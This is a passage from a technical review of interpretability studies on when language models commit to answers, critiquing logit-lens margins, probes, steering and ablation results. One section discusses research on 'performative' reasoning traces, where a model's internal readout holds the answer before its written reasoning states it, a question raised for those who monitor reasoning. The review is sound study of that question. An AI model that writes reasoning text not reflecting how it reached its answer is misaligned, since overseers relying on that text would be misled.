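Zhang and colleagues then tested how well a linear map could recover $\delta_t$ from the vector at each of the model's 36 layers. The correlation between the predicted and actual margins was highest at layers 20 to 23, where it was 0.886, 0.897, 0.902 and 0.890 respectively. These differences are too small for the peak to show at which layer the model settles its answer. A correlation of 0.90 also leaves about a fifth of the variation in the margin unexplained.

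The table gives results for layer 21, including how often the map picked the right leader when the actual margin was at least 5 in either direction.

| Prompt tested | Correlation, map trained on same prompt | Right leader at large margins | Correlation, map trained on other prompts | Right leader at large margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.955 | 99.1% | 0.770 | 96.5% |
| Reworded | 0.950 | 98.8% | 0.444 | 70.1% |
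| Different answer words | 0.929 | 98.2% | 0.728 | 87.7% |

When the wording is familiar, the map is nearly perfect on cases where the model's actual output margin is large. But a user who had only the layer-21 vector wouldn't know that margin, and the results don't show how accurate the map is when its own predicted margin is large. The drop to 70.1% on reworded prompts shows that the direction encoding the answer depends partly on the wording, so a threshold set on one prompt may not work on another.

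#### Without hindsight

The definition of commitment depends on the final answer, so it can't be used while the model is still writing. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule that uses only the margins so far, stopping at the first margin of at least 2 for which the last three available signs agree. On the three versions of the even-or-odd task, the leading answer at that point matched the final one only 51% to 52% of the time, which is about chance level.

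The rule failed because it stopped almost immediately. On the original prompt, the verdict came after 43.1 tokens on average, and the rule stopped 42.9 tokens before it. At that point the model had not yet added any numbers, and there were usually fewer than three signs to compare. The large early margin probably reflects a preference for one of the two words regardless of the question. On the task of comparing two sums, the same rule was right 95% of the time.

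Rules tuned on some responses and tested on others did much better, with 90% to 100% agreement. They also required the response to be 35% to 75% complete. If completeness means the share of tokens written before the verdict, as it does elsewhere in the study, applying the rule would require knowing in advance when the verdict will come. That is easy to estimate when responses follow a fixed template, but not when they are free-form.

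### Three onset layers for the same answers

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 24 layers, a question and two documents with incompatible answers. One document might say that Ireland became independent in 1922, and the other that it did in 1985. The model often picked one answer without mentioning the conflict. Across 30 items, Assefa and Cho used three measures to look for the layer at which a preference for one document first appeared.

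| Measure | Median onset |
|---|---|
| Logit-lens margin between the first tokens of the two answers | Layer 4.5 |
| Signal from MLP neurons that predict which document the model uses | Layer 11 |
| Signal from attention alone | Layer 15 |

The estimates span 10.5 layers, almost half of the network. Assefa and Cho take the first estimate to mean that a preference for one token exists well before the neurons' signal, and they interpret that signal as a later reading of the commitment. The early margin could instead be mostly lens bias. The logit lens is least reliable in the first layers, and with two candidates even a random margin favours the eventual answer half the time. Assefa and Cho don't state how large the margin had to be to count as an onset, or whether it had to keep favouring the same token.

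The onset at layer 11 is partly due to the method. Most of the roughly 156 selected neurons are in layers 11 to 14, so their combined signal could hardly become strong much earlier. The paper reports only medians, so it's unknown whether the three onsets come in the same order on most items.

#### The same sum along another direction

The study's evidence for those neurons uses additive attribution, but with a different direction. Instead of the difference between two rows of the unembedding, Assefa and Cho used $\hat v$, the difference between the average layer-13 vectors for answers from the second document and from the first, scaled to length 1. If neuron $j$ has activation $z_j$ and output weights $w_j^{\text{out}}$, the selected neurons together contribute

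$$\sum_j z_j\,(w_j^{\text{out}} \cdot \hat v).$$

This sum separated answers based on the second document from answers based on the first with an AUROC of 0.934. Random sets of neurons from the same layers averaged 0.536, although 2 of 100 sets did at least as well as the selected neurons.

The whole layer-13 vector did even better, with an AUROC of 0.994, but it is an average over the tokens where the model states its answer. A vector from the end of the prompt was a much weaker predictor. The high score therefore shows that the model's choice is readable while it is writing the answer, which isn't strong evidence that the model decided earlier.

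Steering gives better evidence that the direction matters. Before steering, the model used the second document in 103 of 200 cases. Adding a multiple of $\hat v$ to the vectors entering layer 13 switched 41 of the other 97 answers to the second document, and subtracting it switched 35 of the 103 to the first. Adding and subtracting each switched only one answer the wrong way, and a random direction had almost no effect on how often the model used each document. The vectors at layer 13 therefore help to determine the answer. But the experiment didn't include steering along the logit-lens direction at layer 4 or 5, so it doesn't support the earliest onset.

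They also ran a small patching test on pairs of prompts that had the documents in opposite orders. Copying one attention head's output at layer 11 recovered about 65% of the neurons' signal, averaged over 14 pairs. The test measured the effect on an internal signal, not on the margin between the answers.

### Answers that appear before the written reasoning reaches them

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and people who monitor these models want to know whether the text reflects how the model reached the answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine models on seven sets of questions. At the end of each reasoning step, they recorded whether the logit lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3 and whether the text had stated that answer yet. These two measures agreed on an average of 61.9% of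 steps, ranging from 4.4% for one pairing of model and question set to 91.6% for another.

This tests the correct answer's probability rather than its margin, so an answer can reach the 0.3 threshold without ranking first. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.3 and another token has 0.6, the correct answer's margin over that token is −0.69. The method also tracks the correct answer instead of the model's own. If a model grows confident in a wrong answer and never mentions the right one, both records stay at "no" and count as agreement. The choice of threshold made little difference, as average agreement changed by less than 0.003 between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5.

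Li and colleagues label 58.0% of the mismatches they detected "confabulated steps", in which the model has supposedly settled on an answer but keeps writing as if it hasn't. The label applies to any mismatch in which the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02 between steps, even if the text has already stated the answer and the lens still gives it almost no probability. Such cases may be common, because about 85% of the confabulated steps come from responses in which the lens did not detect the answer at least two steps before the text stated it. On MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, the text typically came first.

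In the 1,704 of these steps examined more closely, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.85, which supports the paper's interpretation for that sample. The paper also emphasizes that the answer never changed during these steps, but the definition nearly guarantees this by requiring the probability to stay almost constant.

#### Checks with other decoders

Patchscopes copies a vector into a different prompt and has the model describe it in words. It agreed with the logit lens about whether the answer was present on 75.6% of steps at middle layers and 74.7% at the last layer. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes detected the answer and the lens didn't. Li and colleagues conclude that the lens is conservative. At middle layers, though, the lens may almost never have detected the answer, which would leave almost no cases where it could detect one that Patchscopes missed.

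They also infer that 61.9% is a lower bound on the true agreement between the readout and the text. That doesn't follow, because a more sensitive decoder would find some answers before the text states them, which would create new mismatches.

Tuned lenses trained on 30 examples gave the same yes-or-no result as the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in four pairings of model and question set. This suggests that the choice between the two lenses matters little at this threshold. But two lenses that nearly always gave "no" would also agree, so it's hard to say more without the share of steps on which both found the answer.

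#### Removing the answer direction

To test whether the readout reflects something the model uses, Li and colleagues edited the vector at the last position. With $\hat d$ as the correct answer's row of the unembedding, scaled to length 1, the edited vector is

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d.$$

They tried strengths $\alpha$ of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the one with the largest effect on the answer's probability. The table shows how often the final answer changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, by the depth of the edited layer. Each test used 60 questions for the 7-billion-parameter models and 20 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

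| Model and questions | 50% depth | 75% | 86% | 93–97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 7% | 7% | 23% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, planning | 38% | 25% | 27% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, planning | 10% | 25% | 55% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, maths | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The 55% is 11 of 20 questions. On graduate-level science questions, no edit changed more than 10% of answers.

A strength of 1 removes the component along $\hat d$. A strength of 10 reverses it and makes it nine times as large. If the original component was slightly negative, the edit pushes the model towards the answer token, which could explain one response that broke down into repeated fragments of the answer. Some of the changes in correctness therefore reflect damaged text. Li and colleagues don't report the effect of editing random directions, which would show how many of the changes do.

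Even a clean removal wouldn't show that the model had already settled on the answer. The later layers add to the edited vector, so the edit carries through to the final vector and directly changes the answer's logit. The removal could therefore stop the model from outputting the answer even if the model hadn't settled on it earlier.

Cutting the reasoning short is a more direct test. Li and colleagues stopped responses at the confabulated step where the correct answer had the highest probability and asked for an answer immediately. The models were right 7.8 percentage points more often than when stopped at a random step, and 2.8 points more often than when stopped one or two steps away. So a high readout probability for the correct answer is some indication that the model could already answer. Stopping at that step had no advantage over stopping nearby on maths and graduate-level science,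 where later steps may still contribute to the answer.

### When a large margin dates a decision

A researcher might infer from a large margin at layer $\ell$ that the answer is settled by that layer, a claim that additive attribution makes precise. Let $M$ be the combined contribution to the final margin of everything up to layer $\ell$, and $R$ the combined contribution of later layers, both computed with the final scale. The final margin is then $M + R$, so the choice between the two candidates is settled by layer $\ell$ only if $R$ cannot realistically outweigh $M$.

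Suppose the margin $M$ is 4, and $R$ is normally distributed across similar inputs with a mean of 1. If the standard deviation of $R$ is 3, it reverses the answer on about 5% of those inputs. If the standard deviation is 1, it does so on fewer than one in a million. Because the risk of reversal can vary this much at the same margin, a threshold has to be based on measured reversals and account for any constant preference for one answer.

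The top answer also has to keep its lead in later layers. A saturation layer meets this condition by definition, but it can be identified only after the later layers have been computed, and those layers do overturn some confident readouts. The Hard Decision Layer doesn't require the top answer to stay the same afterwards. Finally, researchers have to show through an intervention that the model uses what the margin measures. The three studies that estimate when a model settles an answer meet these conditions to different degrees.

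| Study | Threshold | Stability | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Output margin of 2 | No change of leader before the verdict | Steering moved the margin by 0.12 on average and changed no final answers |
| Assefa and Cho | Not stated for the onsets | Not stated for the onsets | Steering at layer 13 switched 34% to 42% of answers in the intended direction |
| Li and colleagues | Answer probability of 0.3 | Not required for the agreement score | Editing the answer direction changed correctness in 0% to 55% of cases |

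None of the three studies meets all the conditions for a margin at a particular layer. Zhang and colleagues use the strictest definition, but it locates decisions by token rather than by layer. Assefa and Cho show the clearest causal effect, but it is for a learned direction at layer 13, not for the logit-lens margin that appears at layer 4.5.

A small margin also does not reliably show that the model has yet to settle on an answer. Earlier positions may already hold the information it needs, and later heads may only have to copy that information to the last position. On the indirect-object task, Xu found that removing Pythia's previous-token heads, in layers 1 to 7, cut top-1 accuracy by 82 points, while removing its late name movers raised accuracy by 7. Xu takes this to mean that the answer is already encoded before the name movers act, although removing early heads could also damage processing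 that many tasks need.

A researcher could directly test whether a large margin at layer $\ell$ means the answer is settled by intervening on later layers. They would choose a margin threshold on one set of prompts, then take new prompts that pass it and replace the outputs of later attention heads with those from a matching prompt that has the opposite answer. If the model still gave its original answer, it would not have needed the information from those heads to settle it. If the answer changed, the lead at layer $\ell$ could still have been reversed.
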